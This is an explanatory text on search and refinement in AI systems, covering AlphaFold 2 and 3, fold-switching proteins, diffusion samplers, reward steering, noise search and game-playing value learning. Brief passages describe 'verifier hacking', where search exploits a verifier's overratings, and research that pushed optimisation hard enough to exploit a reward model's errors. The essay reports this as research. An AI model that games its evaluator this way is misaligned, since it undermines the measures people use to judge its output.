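Refinement needs some way to tell which changes are improvements. In the first AlphaFold, a neural network predicted the distances between amino acids, and the program turned those predictions into an explicit function that scored any shape (Senior, 2020). It then improved the shape by gradient descent on that score. AlphaFold 2 has no such function written into it, but it might have learned one.

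Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold did learn such a function. They call it an "energy" because real proteins tend to fold into shapes with low energy. The term here means a function that has its best values near the protein's true structure and generally reflects how likely the sequence is to take a given shape, rather than literal physical energy.

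They hypothesize that AlphaFold finds a structure in two stages. Related sequences first lead it to roughly the right region of the space of shapes. Its later layers then act as an "unrolled optimizer". An optimizer normally repeats one instruction in a loop, and unrolling it means writing out each pass as a separate layer. For instance, three steps of Newton's rule could become three layers, each making one correction.

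The first stage matters because small downhill steps can end in a valley that isn't the deepest. For example, the function x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x has two valleys, a deeper one near x = −1.04, where its value is about −1.31, and a shallower one near x = 0.96, where its value is about −0.71. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the deeper valley from −0.5, but from 0.5 it gets stuck in the shallower one. A protein's energy has vastly more valleys, so an optimizer that only moves downhill needs a good starting point.

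The hypothesis predicts that AlphaFold should be able to estimate a structure's accuracy without related sequences, even when it cannot find that structure by itself. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this with decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, with no related sequences. They also hid the decoy's amino acids, because AlphaFold's confidence scores were too high when these matched the protein's.

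They scored each decoy by multiplying three numbers: AlphaFold's two confidence estimates and the similarity between the decoy and the structure AlphaFold produced from it. They measured similarity with the TM score, which is 1 for identical shapes. Suppose the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8. If AlphaFold barely changes the decoy and the similarity is 0.95, the score is 0.68. If it changes the decoy a lot and the similarity is 0.5, the score is 0.36.

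The main test used 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. Roney and Ovchinnikov compared the ranking by AlphaFold's score with the ranking by true accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.925, where 1 is a perfect ordering. DeepAccNet, a leading network built for this task, reached 0.831, and Rosetta's energy function reached 0.760. The decoys that AlphaFold ranked first had an average TM score of 0.933 against the true structures. But when AlphaFold predicted the same proteins without related sequences or a template, its structures averaged only 0.408.

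This gap is good evidence that AlphaFold can evaluate structures that it cannot find. In Newell and Simon's terms, it has a test for solutions, but its generator cannot reach them unaided. The results also held up on proteins from the 2020 contest, where AlphaFold's score beat every ranking method that had taken part. AlphaFold's training structures were all from April 2018 or earlier, so it is less likely that it simply recalled the answers.

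The test gives weaker support to the other half of the hypothesis, that the layers descend this energy. A network could learn to estimate the quality of a structure without using that estimate to revise it. The third factor in the score gives a little evidence of descent, since it measures how far AlphaFold moves each decoy, and an optimizer should barely change a good structure. But Roney and Ovchinnikov measured only what went into the network and what came out.

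Gut and Lemmin tested the hypothesis differently, by damaging structures and checking whether AlphaFold could repair them without related sequences. When they flattened the proteins onto a plane, the average TM score fell to 0.49, and AlphaFold raised it to 0.86. When they flattened the proteins onto a line, AlphaFold reached only 0.44.

Gut and Lemmin also removed the side chains, the parts that stick out from the backbone, and had AlphaFold put them back in a single pass. Its average error was 0.91 ångströms, about the same as the 0.90 for FASPR, a program that uses tree search to choose among standard positions for each side chain. They conclude that AlphaFold has learned an accurate energy function, but one that works best for local interactions. This is consistent with an optimizer that can refine a structure but needs help finding the right region of possible structures.

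### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two quite different structures, for instance when they bind to another molecule. They are a hard test of the idea of a learned energy, because a system that had learned the energies involved should rate both structures as good. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) generated more than 280,000 predictions for 92 of these proteins. They used several versions of AlphaFold and two methods designed to produce more varied structures. AlphaFold found both folds for only 32 of the 92, even though most of the structures were probably in its training data. It succeeded for one of seven other proteins that had a fold outside its training data.

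Chakravarty and colleagues also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to pairs of folds. It picked the more stable fold 50% of the time, no better than chance. AlphaFold's ordinary confidence scores did badly too. With one method for producing varied structures, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70% of the most confident ones.

Their most detailed case is RfaH, a bacterial protein with a section that can be either a bundle of helices or a flat sheet. On the first pass, AlphaFold predicted the sheet. Over the next two recycles, the section turned into helices. AlphaFold draws a new sample of related sequences for each pass, so Chakravarty and colleagues tested whether the new samples caused the change. They ran each sample separately without recycling and got the sheet every time, so something else in the recycling process had produced the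 helices.

They suspected that AlphaFold had memorized the structure. When they gave it only the sequence of the switching section, with no related sequences and no recycling, it predicted helices in all 25 attempts. In experiments, that section forms a sheet on its own and forms helices only as part of the whole protein. The whole protein's structure was probably in the training data, so AlphaFold seems to have associated the sequence with helices, even where they are wrong.

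Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold-switched conformations*, tested this more directly with CFold. CFold has the same design as AlphaFold 2, but other researchers trained it on a smaller set of structures that left out many alternative folds. Schafer and Porter chose eight fold-switching proteins and generated 1,300 to 4,300 structures for each. For seven of the proteins, CFold's training set lacked the second fold. CFold predicted only one of these seven folds accurately and with high confidence, and that prediction fails a stricter accuracy standard.

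CFold could also have learned less about proteins in general because its training set was smaller. Schafer and Porter acknowledge this but think it's unlikely to explain the result. CFold had more than 50,000 training structures, and earlier work found that the same design does nearly as well with 10,000 as with over 100,000. The cleanest test would be to retrain AlphaFold on everything except these alternative folds, which they say would take very substantial computing resources.

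Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue that AlphaFold does infer alternative folds from related sequences. They found 12 small groups of sequences from which AlphaFold often predicted the correct fold of RfaH or of another protein, Mad2. Scrambling the columns of the aligned sequences, which should destroy most of the evolutionary clues, made AlphaFold succeed less often. Lee and Porter (2026) responded in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. They ran the same 12 groups through CFold and got no correct structure in 1,200 attempts.

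These two results are compatible, because AlphaFold may need the clues in the sequences to retrieve a fold that it learned in training. Lee and Porter say that the important question is whether it must have learned the fold already. The evidence from CFold suggests that it usually must when the second fold is very different. Results are better for smaller changes of shape. CFold's developers reported that it predicted 57% of alternative structures that were not in its training data. All three papers cited here that argue for memorisation come from Porter's group, though Lee and Porter cite others with similar findings.

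The fold-switching results are strong evidence against the version of the unrolled-optimizer hypothesis in which AlphaFold has learned the physics of folding in general. They are weaker evidence against Roney and Ovchinnikov's more modest claim. A function could be excellent at comparing decoys, most of which are wrong to some degree, and still be useless for comparing the two folds of a switching protein, which are both real and may have similar energies.

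Memorisation and optimisation can also occur together. A learned energy function might assign very low energy to structures from the training data, so that refinement moves towards them. RfaH would then behave much the same during recycling as if the network had retrieved a stored structure and blended it in. Distinguishing these two explanations would require evidence about the network's internal computation, which none of these experiments provides.

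### AlphaFold inside a search

People can build a search around AlphaFold, whatever happens inside it. The simplest way is to run it many times and keep the best result. AFsample does this by randomly switching off parts of the network on each run to produce different structures, then ranking them by confidence. When Yin and Pierce tried it on 37 antibody complexes, its top-ranked structure was good for 51% of them, compared with 35% for the newer version of AlphaFold in its standard form.

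That gain was much larger than the gain from extra recycling, but it also took far more computation. *Improving peptide-protein docking with AlphaFold-Multimer using forced sampling* found that more recycles and more samples each improved predictions of how short protein fragments attach to larger proteins, and that using both helped most. The study generated up to 1,000 structures per case, but most of the improvement came from the first 125.

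Roney and Ovchinnikov built a search that uses AlphaFold's confidence in one structure to guide the next attempt. It links two copies of the network. The first, the generator, predicts a structure from a made-up amino acid sequence. The second, the discriminator, receives that structure as a template, together with the real target sequence, and estimates how well the two fit. The program then calculates how to change the made-up sequence to raise the discriminator's confidence, makes the change and repeats. The made-up sequence is used only to explore possible structures for the target.

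Without related sequences, this loop improved the TM score by more than 0.1 on 50 of 123 proteins, compared with ordinary AlphaFold using three recycles. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest the loop did better because it searches more widely than the unrolled optimizer inside the network. The loop also runs both copies again after every change, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. It sometimes got stuck on poor structures with low confidence, which often happens when an optimizer climbs uphill from one starting point.

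The loop easily fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it has an explicit score. It is still iterative refinement, since it revises only one sequence. Running it from several starting points and keeping the best result would also make it a generate-and-evaluate search.

The same approach can design new proteins by fixing the shape and changing the sequence. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold the desired backbone as a template and adjusted the sequence until the network predicted that it would fold into that backbone. They tested this on backbones from natural proteins. On average, the designed sequence had the same amino acid as the natural one at 29.1% of positions, comparable to design methods based on Rosetta. Without the template, the designs matched the natural sequences less well, probably because AlphaFold often failed to recognise sequences that would have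 folded correctly.

BindCraft, a program published in 2025, uses AlphaFold 2 to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. It repeatedly adjusts a protein's sequence to improve the predicted fit with the target. It produces many designs this way and filters them before anyone makes them in a laboratory. BindCraft therefore uses structure prediction to choose among possible new proteins, rather than to describe existing ones as is usual.

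## Removing noise step by step: diffusion models

A diffusion model also reaches its answer by revising one draft over many steps. AlphaFold 2 starts every structure from the same point, but a diffusion model starts from random noise, so it can give many different answers to the same request. Many image and video generators work this way, as does the part of AlphaFold 3 (2024) that places the atoms.

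### Training and sampling

Training starts with clean data, such as photographs. The training program adds random noise to every pixel, and the network learns to predict the clean photograph from the noisy one. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and the network receives it as an input. Training covers many noise levels, from faint grain to noise that hides almost all of the photograph.

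Several clean images could have produced the same noisy image. Training penalises squared error, so the network's best estimate is an average of the possible originals, weighted by how likely each one is. This estimate is sharp when there is little noise, but it approaches the average of the whole training set as the noise increases, as Karras, Aittala and colleagues show in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022).

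To produce a new image, the sampler starts with pure noise and works through a list of falling noise levels that ends at 0. At each level σ, the network takes the current draft x and makes its best guess D of the clean image. The sampler then moves x part of the way towards D. If s is the next noise level, the rule is:

x → D + (s/σ) · (x − D)

If the next noise level is half the current one, x moves halfway to D, and if it is 0, x moves all the way. Karras and colleagues use a version of this rule that adds a correction to each step to generate small photographs with 35 runs of the network.

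The rule can also be described as climbing a landscape that, at each noise level, is higher where noisy images are more common. The score is the gradient of the log-density, which gives the direction in which the logarithm of the height rises fastest and how steeply it rises. It equals (D − x)/σ², so each step adds σ(σ − s) times the score to x. The network supplies an uphill direction at every step, and the sampler never needs to compute the height.

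### A data set with two answers

The smallest interesting case has two equally common data points, −1 and +1. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) analyses this case, which needs no network because a formula gives the best guess. If the noisy value is x, the odds that it came from +1 are e^(2x/σ²) to 1. Averaging −1 and +1 with these odds gives the best guess, tanh(x/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1.

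Suppose the sampler starts at x = 0.8 and uses the noise levels 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. At first there is a 60% chance that x came from +1, so the best guess is 0.20. Halving the noise moves x to the midpoint between 0.80 and 0.20, much as Newton's rule moved to the midpoint between x and 2/x.

| Noise level σ | Current x | Best guess | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
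| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Starting at −0.8 gives the mirror image, ending at −0.96. More steps make the answer more accurate, and adding one at noise level 0.25 brings its magnitude to 1.00. But extra steps cannot change whether the process ends near +1 or −1. The initial noise determines that, because x keeps its sign throughout and no step compares the two answers.

In the first two steps, x moves away from +1, where it eventually ends up. When σ is 1 or more, the landscape has a single peak at 0, and the score points there. When σ drops below 1, the peak splits in two, and the new peaks move towards −1 and +1 as the noise falls. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) shows that the same equation describes a simple model of a magnet, which settles into one of two orientations as it cools.

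Some samplers add a little noise between steps, so a draft can still cross from one side to the other around the time of the split. Later, when the peaks are well separated, a small disturbance dies out and the draft returns to the nearer peak.

### Climbing a landscape or drawing a sample

One could reasonably call this a search, because the sampler repeatedly moves uphill, much as gradient descent moves downhill, and Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer. With more data points, the landscape also splits many times. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) interprets these splits as a decision tree whose branching points each roughly separate two sets of data points. But the sampler follows a single path down this tree, without visiting other branches or backtracking, and it has no scores for comparing them.

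The main argument against calling this search is that the sampler has a different aim. It should produce each answer in proportion to its probability, whereas a search for the most probable answer should return the same one every time. Suppose that +1 made up 90% of the data instead of half. A perfect diffusion sampler would still return −1 in one run out of ten, while an optimizer that did so would be wrong in those runs.

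With real images, the point of highest density is not a good answer. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, modified a sampler to switch partway through from ordinary sampling to a rule that seeks very high density. Depending on when the switch happens, the results are blurry pictures or cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. In a test on small photographs, none of the 512 ordinary samples that started from the same half-denoised draft had a higher density than these images. In another test, blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density, and stronger blurring raised it more.

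A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up about once in 38,000 sets of 100 tosses. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is far less probable, but there are so many of these sequences that about one set in eight produces one. Detailed photographs are like the sequences with some tails, and a blank or blurry image is like the all-heads sequence.

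So a sampler that reached the point of highest probability density would work less well. Ordinary samplers that add noise between steps don't track this density, and Karczewski and colleagues had to derive an extra equation to do so. This evidence describes the sampling loop and doesn't show what the network computes within a single step.

Extra computation can also improve samples without any selection. Kang, Yoon and Ahn (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling in Diffusion Models through Iterative Partial Refinement*, used a diffusion model that fills in Sudoku grids with images of handwritten digits. They replaced a random quarter of the cells in a finished grid with noise and had the model fill them in again using the other cells as context. The clues stayed fixed. After 50 rounds, the share of valid grids rose from 55.8% to 75.0%.

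The rules of Sudoku provide an exact test for a finished grid, but the program never applied it and kept every new version, better or worse. The gain depended on revising different cells in different rounds. When Kang and colleagues redid the same cells each time, only 57.0% of the grids were valid. When they replaced half of the cells at once, 54.2% were valid, slightly fewer than with no revision, probably because this discarded too many correct digits.

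### Steering with a reward

People often want images with a particular quality, which they can express as a reward, a function that assigns a number to a finished image. One approach is to make images with higher rewards more likely. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a target distribution in which the probability of each image is multiplied by e^(λr), where r is its reward and λ sets how much the reward matters.

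In the two-point example, suppose −1 has a reward of 1 and +1 has a reward of 0. With λ = 0, each appears half the time. −1 appears in 73% of samples with λ = 1 and in 99.3% with λ = 5. As λ grows, sampling gets closer to maximisation, which would always return −1.

A sampler can aim for this target through gradient guidance, which adds the gradient of the reward to the score so that each step also moves the draft towards a higher reward. This gives the process an explicit objective, which brings it closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, but it still has only one draft and so no candidates to choose between.

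Singhal and colleagues propose a method called Feynman–Kac steering, which chooses among several drafts as it denoises them in parallel. At a few steps, it scores each draft by the reward for the network's current best guess of the finished image. It then draws a new set of drafts from the old one, favouring those with high scores, so that promising drafts are copied and poor ones tend to disappear. This is a generate-and-evaluate search that uses a refinement process to generate its candidates.

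Tests of the steering method used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, and a reward network trained on human preferences. The images were scored on GenEval, which checks whether an image has the objects the prompt asks for, in the right numbers, colours and positions. Ordinary sampling scored 0.44. Gradient guidance scored 0.45 and took 20 seconds per image instead of 2.4. Steering with four drafts scored 0.54 in 8.1 seconds. Picking the best of four finished images scored 0.52, so most of steering's gain over ordinary sampling came from having several images to choose from. Scoring the drafts during generation added the other 0.02.

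Selection can also bring out answers that a model would almost never give otherwise. Steering eight drafts with a reward for toxic language raised a text diffusion model's share of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7% without changing its weights. The method also doesn't need a reward with a gradient. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies it to Boltz-2, a diffusion model for protein structures, because most good ways to score such structures have no usable gradient.

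### Searching for a good starting noise

If the initial noise determines the answer, one can search for a good initial noise. *ProxySearch* (2026) describes the basic version, which draws N samples of random noise, turns each into an image, scores the images with an evaluator, and returns the best one. Researchers in this field call the evaluator a verifier.

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared searching over noises with taking more denoising steps. Extra steps stop helping much after a few dozen, but the search kept improving the images well beyond that point. With the image generator FLUX.1-dev, they used 2,880 runs of the network per prompt for the search, enough for 96 candidates at 30 steps each. Their best verifier combined the rankings from three networks that rate images. A separate language model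 gave the chosen images an average score of 88.2 out of 100, compared with 84.3 without search.

Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that use earlier scores to decide where to look next. One starts with random noise, tries small variations on it, moves to the best and repeats. The other adds fresh noise to half-finished drafts and keeps the most promising results. With the combined verifier, these methods scored 87.3 and 86.8, slightly below plain random search. They think the local methods do worse because they have to improve gradually from a mediocre start.

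The choice of verifier mattered more for the kind of image produced. When the search used a network that predicts how attractive people find an image, the images became more attractive but matched their prompts slightly less well. Using a network that measures how well an image matches its prompt improved the match but made the images less attractive. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. The search finds images the verifier rates highly, including those it overrates. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests deliberately using this to find a verifier's weaknesses and train a better one.

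Finishing every candidate before judging it wastes a lot of work if the result is settled early. In *Keystone*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured when the result is settled. They used a ten-step sampler that adds fresh noise as it runs, and ran groups of six drafts identical except for the noise at one step. They checked whether all six finished images got the same GenEval verdict. Changing the noise at one of the first two steps altered the verdict far more often than changing it at steps 4 to 7. This agrees with the two-point example, in which a draft can change sides only early.

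The network's best guess at any step can also serve as a preview of the finished image. Early previews are blurry, but they often show how many objects there will be and where. Fan and colleagues had a general-purpose model answer specific questions about each preview, such as whether there are exactly four bananas. They tested it on pairs of candidates for counting prompts, where only one candidate in each pair would turn out correct. Using previews from step 8 of 40, the model ranked the correct candidate higher 86% of the time. A standard reward network did so 52% of the time, which is about chance.

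This lets a search drop bad candidates early. Running eight candidates to step 8 and finishing only the best takes 96 steps, compared with 320 for finishing all eight. On GenEval, the two search methods built on this idea scored higher than picking the best of eight finished images with any of the other verifiers, and used less than half as many steps.

Those step counts leave out the verifier's compute, which *Flash-BoN* (2026) describes as a common omission. That compute can be substantial when the verifier is a large model. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that uses the image generator's internal activations instead of the finished image. It cut the combined time for generation and verification by 63.3%.

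### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main stages. The first resembles AlphaFold 2's and builds a table of information about every pair of components. The second is a diffusion module that replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module. It starts with random positions for all the atoms and denoises them using the table as a guide. It has to get the overall arrangement right at high noise levels and the local chemistry right at low ones.

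Each sample is one definite structure, so its local details are sharp even when the overall arrangement is uncertain. But the module sometimes generates a plausible structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. The developers reduced this problem by adding predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, because those predictions show such parts as long, loose loops.

A diffusion model can only sample in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, which may be quite different from the real ones. AlphaFold 3's samples, for example, do not reflect how often a molecule takes each shape in reality. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closed when certain molecules bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, and ten samples of the unbound protein were all closed.

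Like AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 ends a standard run with a small generate-and-evaluate search. It uses five random seeds, which are starting points for its random number generator, and draws five diffusion samples for each. Of these 25 structures, it returns the one with the highest confidence after penalties for errors such as overlapping atoms.

Abramson and colleagues found that extra seeds generally help more with antibodies than with other kinds of molecules. The top-ranked predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets kept improving up to 1,000 seeds, at which point about 60% were correct. Hitawala and Gray (2025), in *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antigen and nanobody docking*, used a single seed on their own set of antibodies, and 38.1% of the predictions were correct. The two sets contain different antibodies, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the extra seeds contribute.

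A new seed reruns the whole network, whereas extra diffusion samples reuse the table from the first stage and change only the noise. When Abramson and colleagues took one sample per seed instead of five, the antibody results did not change significantly. AlphaFold 3 therefore seems to determine much of the answer before denoising begins, unlike the two-point example, where only the starting noise mattered.

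After generating many structures, a model still has to identify a good one. Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes*, generated 200 structures for each of 110 complexes, using 40 seeds with five samples each. They measured accuracy with DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 on which anything above 0.23 usually counts as correct. A single structure scored 0.29 on average. Picking the best of the 200 each time, which requires knowing the right answer, would have raised the average to 0.52. The structures that AlphaFold 3 ranked first averaged 0.37, so its ranking achieved about a third of the possible gain.

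AlphaFold 3 often finds a good antibody structure and then ranks a worse one above it. Roney and Ovchinnikov found the reverse with AlphaFold 2, which could identify good structures that it could not find by itself. Across all the structures, AlphaFold 3's confidence has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, so it is fairly good at showing which complexes are easy. But among the structures for a single complex, the average correlation is just 0.28. For one complex, AlphaFold 3 predicted almost identical errors for two structures, although one scored 0.69 and the other 0.04.

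Fromm and colleagues then tested whether the problem was the formula that turns predicted errors into a confidence score. When they put the true errors into it, the top-ranked structures averaged 0.51, close to the best available. The formula works, so better rankings will have to come from more accurate error estimates or a separate evaluator. *ABAG-Rank* takes the second approach by training a model specifically to rank AlphaFold's antibody structures.

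## Learned value estimates: what a network keeps of past search

Game programs also depend on good evaluators, and since the 1950s programmers have improved them by letting programs learn from their own past searches. A program with a better evaluator can play equally well with less search at run time.

### State values and action values

A state value, V(s), predicts the result from a situation s. An action value, Q(s,a), predicts the result of taking action a in that situation and continuing from there. Both depend on how play continues, so the same chess position can have one value for two beginners and another for two perfect players. Under the best possible play, V(s) equals the value of the best action, which is the largest Q(s,a).

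The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ r + γ · (average of V(s′)) ]

Here r is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the next situation. The average is over the situations that chance might produce. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower γ makes later rewards count for less.

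Chess has no randomness and gives no reward before the end, but the opponent moves next. If V(s) is the probability that the player to move wins, and we ignore draws, the equation becomes V(s) = max (1 − V(s′)). Suppose White has three moves, leading to positions worth 0.70, 0.45 and 0.60 to Black. Those positions are worth 0.30, 0.55 and 0.40 to White, so White should play the second move, and the current position is worth 0.55 to White.

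A program with exact values would therefore play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Deeper search helps only because real programs have inexact values. The equation also suggests improving them by adjusting each position's value until it agrees with the values of later positions.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes an early program that learned this way. It ran on an IBM 704 and took about 30 seconds per move. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, and further when a capture was pending. It scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. Then it worked back through the tree to compute a "backed-up" score for the current position, assuming that it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest.

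In the simplest kind of learning, the program saved every position from its games with its backed-up score. Suppose a later search stops after three moves at one of these saved positions. The stored score already reflects three more moves of look-ahead, so the three-move search gives a six-move score. The program saves the new starting position with this deeper score, and a later three-move search that reaches it can give a nine-move score.

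Several early attempts failed because the stored scores didn't reflect progress toward a win. Two kings against one is a win from almost any arrangement, so once the program had stored these wins, every move scored equally well and nothing in the scores led it to finish the game. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly for every move it was backed up, which made the program choose quicker wins and slower losses.

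The program eventually stored about 53,000 positions. It learned to play very good openings and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice, and estimated that a significantly better middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions.

A table helps only with the positions in it, so Samuel also tried a method that generalises. The program compared its formula's score for a position with the backed-up score it found one turn later, and adjusted the formula's weights to bring the two closer. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and replaced those that contributed little. Samuel noted that a perfect version of this method would be equivalent to always looking ahead to the end of the game. Value networks use the same idea, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

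Samuel's program learned by playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learning version won, its weights replaced the copy's. AlphaGo Zero used a similar rule nearly 60 years later, replacing its best network only when a new one won at least 55% of their games.

### What AlphaZero learns from its searches

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learns a game from its rules alone. The network starts with random weights. The program plays against itself, using tree search to choose every move. For each position it saves π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and z, the final result for the player to move (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss).

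Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p come closer to π and its value v comes closer to z. The next games use the adjusted network, whose better move probabilities and values make the search stronger. This produces better examples for the next round of training.

The training program measures the network's error with a loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

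loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The error in the value is the squared difference (z − v)². If v is 0.2, this error is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. A single game is an unreliable measure of a position's value, but minimizing squared error over many games moves v towards the average result. If players win 70 of 100 games from similar positions and lose the other 30, the best v is 0.4.

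The sum −Σ π(a) log p(a) measures how badly the network's probabilities match the search. Suppose the search made 75% of its visits to move A and 25% to move B. The sum is 0.69 if the network assigns 50% to each move, falls to its minimum of 0.56 if it assigns 75% to A and 25% to B, and rises again to 0.65 if it assigns 90% and 10%.

The last part, c‖θ‖², is a small constant times the sum of the network's squared weights. It discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from fitting accidental features of the training games.

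Only the policy is a distillation of search in the strict sense, because it is trained to reproduce the search's choice of moves. The value is trained to predict who won the game, whereas Samuel's formula was trained to match the search's own estimate of the position. Search still affects the value, because search chose every move in the training games. The value can therefore rate a position as winning even if the network would lose it when playing without search.

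Most of the computation goes into producing the training examples. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and only 64 newer ones to train its networks.

In their earlier work on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues measured how well the finished network plays without tree search by having it play the move to which it gave the highest probability. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games, the network rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. With its own search and five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185.

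The network had therefore kept enough from its training to play very strong Go. But a gap of 2,130 points, taken literally, means it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The test used only the policy, so it did not measure how well the value estimates would do alone.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

AlphaZero's tree search is direct optimisation because it works out a move afresh for each position. Its network is amortised optimisation, meaning that it learned beforehand to map positions to answers, which spreads the work of collecting solved examples over many uses. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by a researcher who posts as Beren, brought this distinction from statistics into the alignment debate.

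A commenter on the essay suggested a clearer way to write the two. If L scores how bad an answer y is for a case x, they are roughly:

Direct: answer(x) = the y with the lowest L(x, y)

Amortised: answer(x) = f(x), where training chose f to have a low average error on solved examples

Many systems combine the two, as AlphaGo does. The essay predicts, with a lot of uncertainty, that the first general AI systems will also be hybrids, but mostly amortised.

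The essay argues that the two methods need different resources. A chess program that relies on tree search needs only the rules and enough computation, while an amortised one needs millions of games. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best answer to its problem, but an amortised one would still only make the best prediction it could from its examples. A language model asked for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment would, at best, predict what people today might write under that title.

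The essay also claims that this makes amortised systems easier to predict and probably safer. A direct optimiser can behave in ways quite unlike anything it did before, whereas an amortised system's behaviour should mostly stay close to its training data. Amortised systems also seem less likely to make sudden jumps in ability from little data.

Commenters objected mainly to the claims about safety. One pointed out that any task can be described as modelling a distribution, so describing a system that way doesn't make it benign. The same commenter thought the essay should have given more prominence to the possibility, left to a postscript, that an amortised network does direct optimisation internally. Others noted that people can build direct optimisers around a network, such as AutoGPT, which uses a language model.

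Another commenter asked what happens when the training examples come from a powerful process. If the data include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimiser would find, the network will learn them too, and removing them from the data may be as hard as removing them from a search. Staying close to the training data is therefore reassuring only if somebody understands the data. The concern is realistic, since AlphaGo Zero's self-play discovered corner sequences that human players had not known, and its network learned from those games.

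The essay expresses the hope that unfamiliar behaviour can be characterised precisely in advance. Scaling laws predict how performance improves with more data and computation, but only on cases like those in training. One commenter also doubted that they could give precise predictions for unfamiliar cases, since nobody can list all the ways a case might be unfamiliar.

The two methods can produce different results even when they optimize the same score. Suppose a reward model rates a language model's answers. One can generate many answers at run time and keep the highest rated, or train the language model in advance to give highly rated answers on the first try. A commenter cited research that pushed each method hard enough to exploit the reward model's errors. True quality then declined along a different curve for each method.

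### The same move from a tree, a table and a rule

A single good move reveals little about the method used to find it, as the game of Nim shows. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 objects.

The first player has 12 possible moves. A tree search without shortcuts goes through all 431,128 possible games and finds that only one first move, taking 2 from the heap of 3, wins against every reply.

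A stored table gives the same answer with far less work at run time. Only 120 positions can arise, including the starting one. A program can fill in the table backwards from the empty board, where the player to move has already lost. A position is won if at least one move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and lost if none does. This rule is the Bellman equation with only two values, 1 and 0. The table has 102 won positions and 18 lost ones. Of the 12 positions the first player can reach with the first move, only 1, 4, 5 is lost for the opponent.

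The third method uses the heap sizes in binary, without a tree or a table. In binary, 3 is 011, 4 is 100 and 5 is 101. A position is lost for the player to move if every column contains an even number of 1s. Here the left and right columns each contain two 1s, but the middle column has one, from the heap of 3. Taking 2 from that heap changes 011 to 001 and makes every column even.

For larger heaps, such as 30, 40 and 50, the rule immediately gives a move, which is to take 4 from the heap of 30. The table has no entry for this position, and a search through every game would take far too long. A trained network falls between the table and the rule, because it can give answers for positions that were not in its training data, but those answers are not guaranteed to be right.

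Chess players have real tables of this kind, called endgame tablebases. Programs build them backwards from final positions such as checkmate, and they give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection* (2021) uses tablebases as an answer key to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The whole game has too many positions to store this way, about 10^47 according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

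### Chess without search

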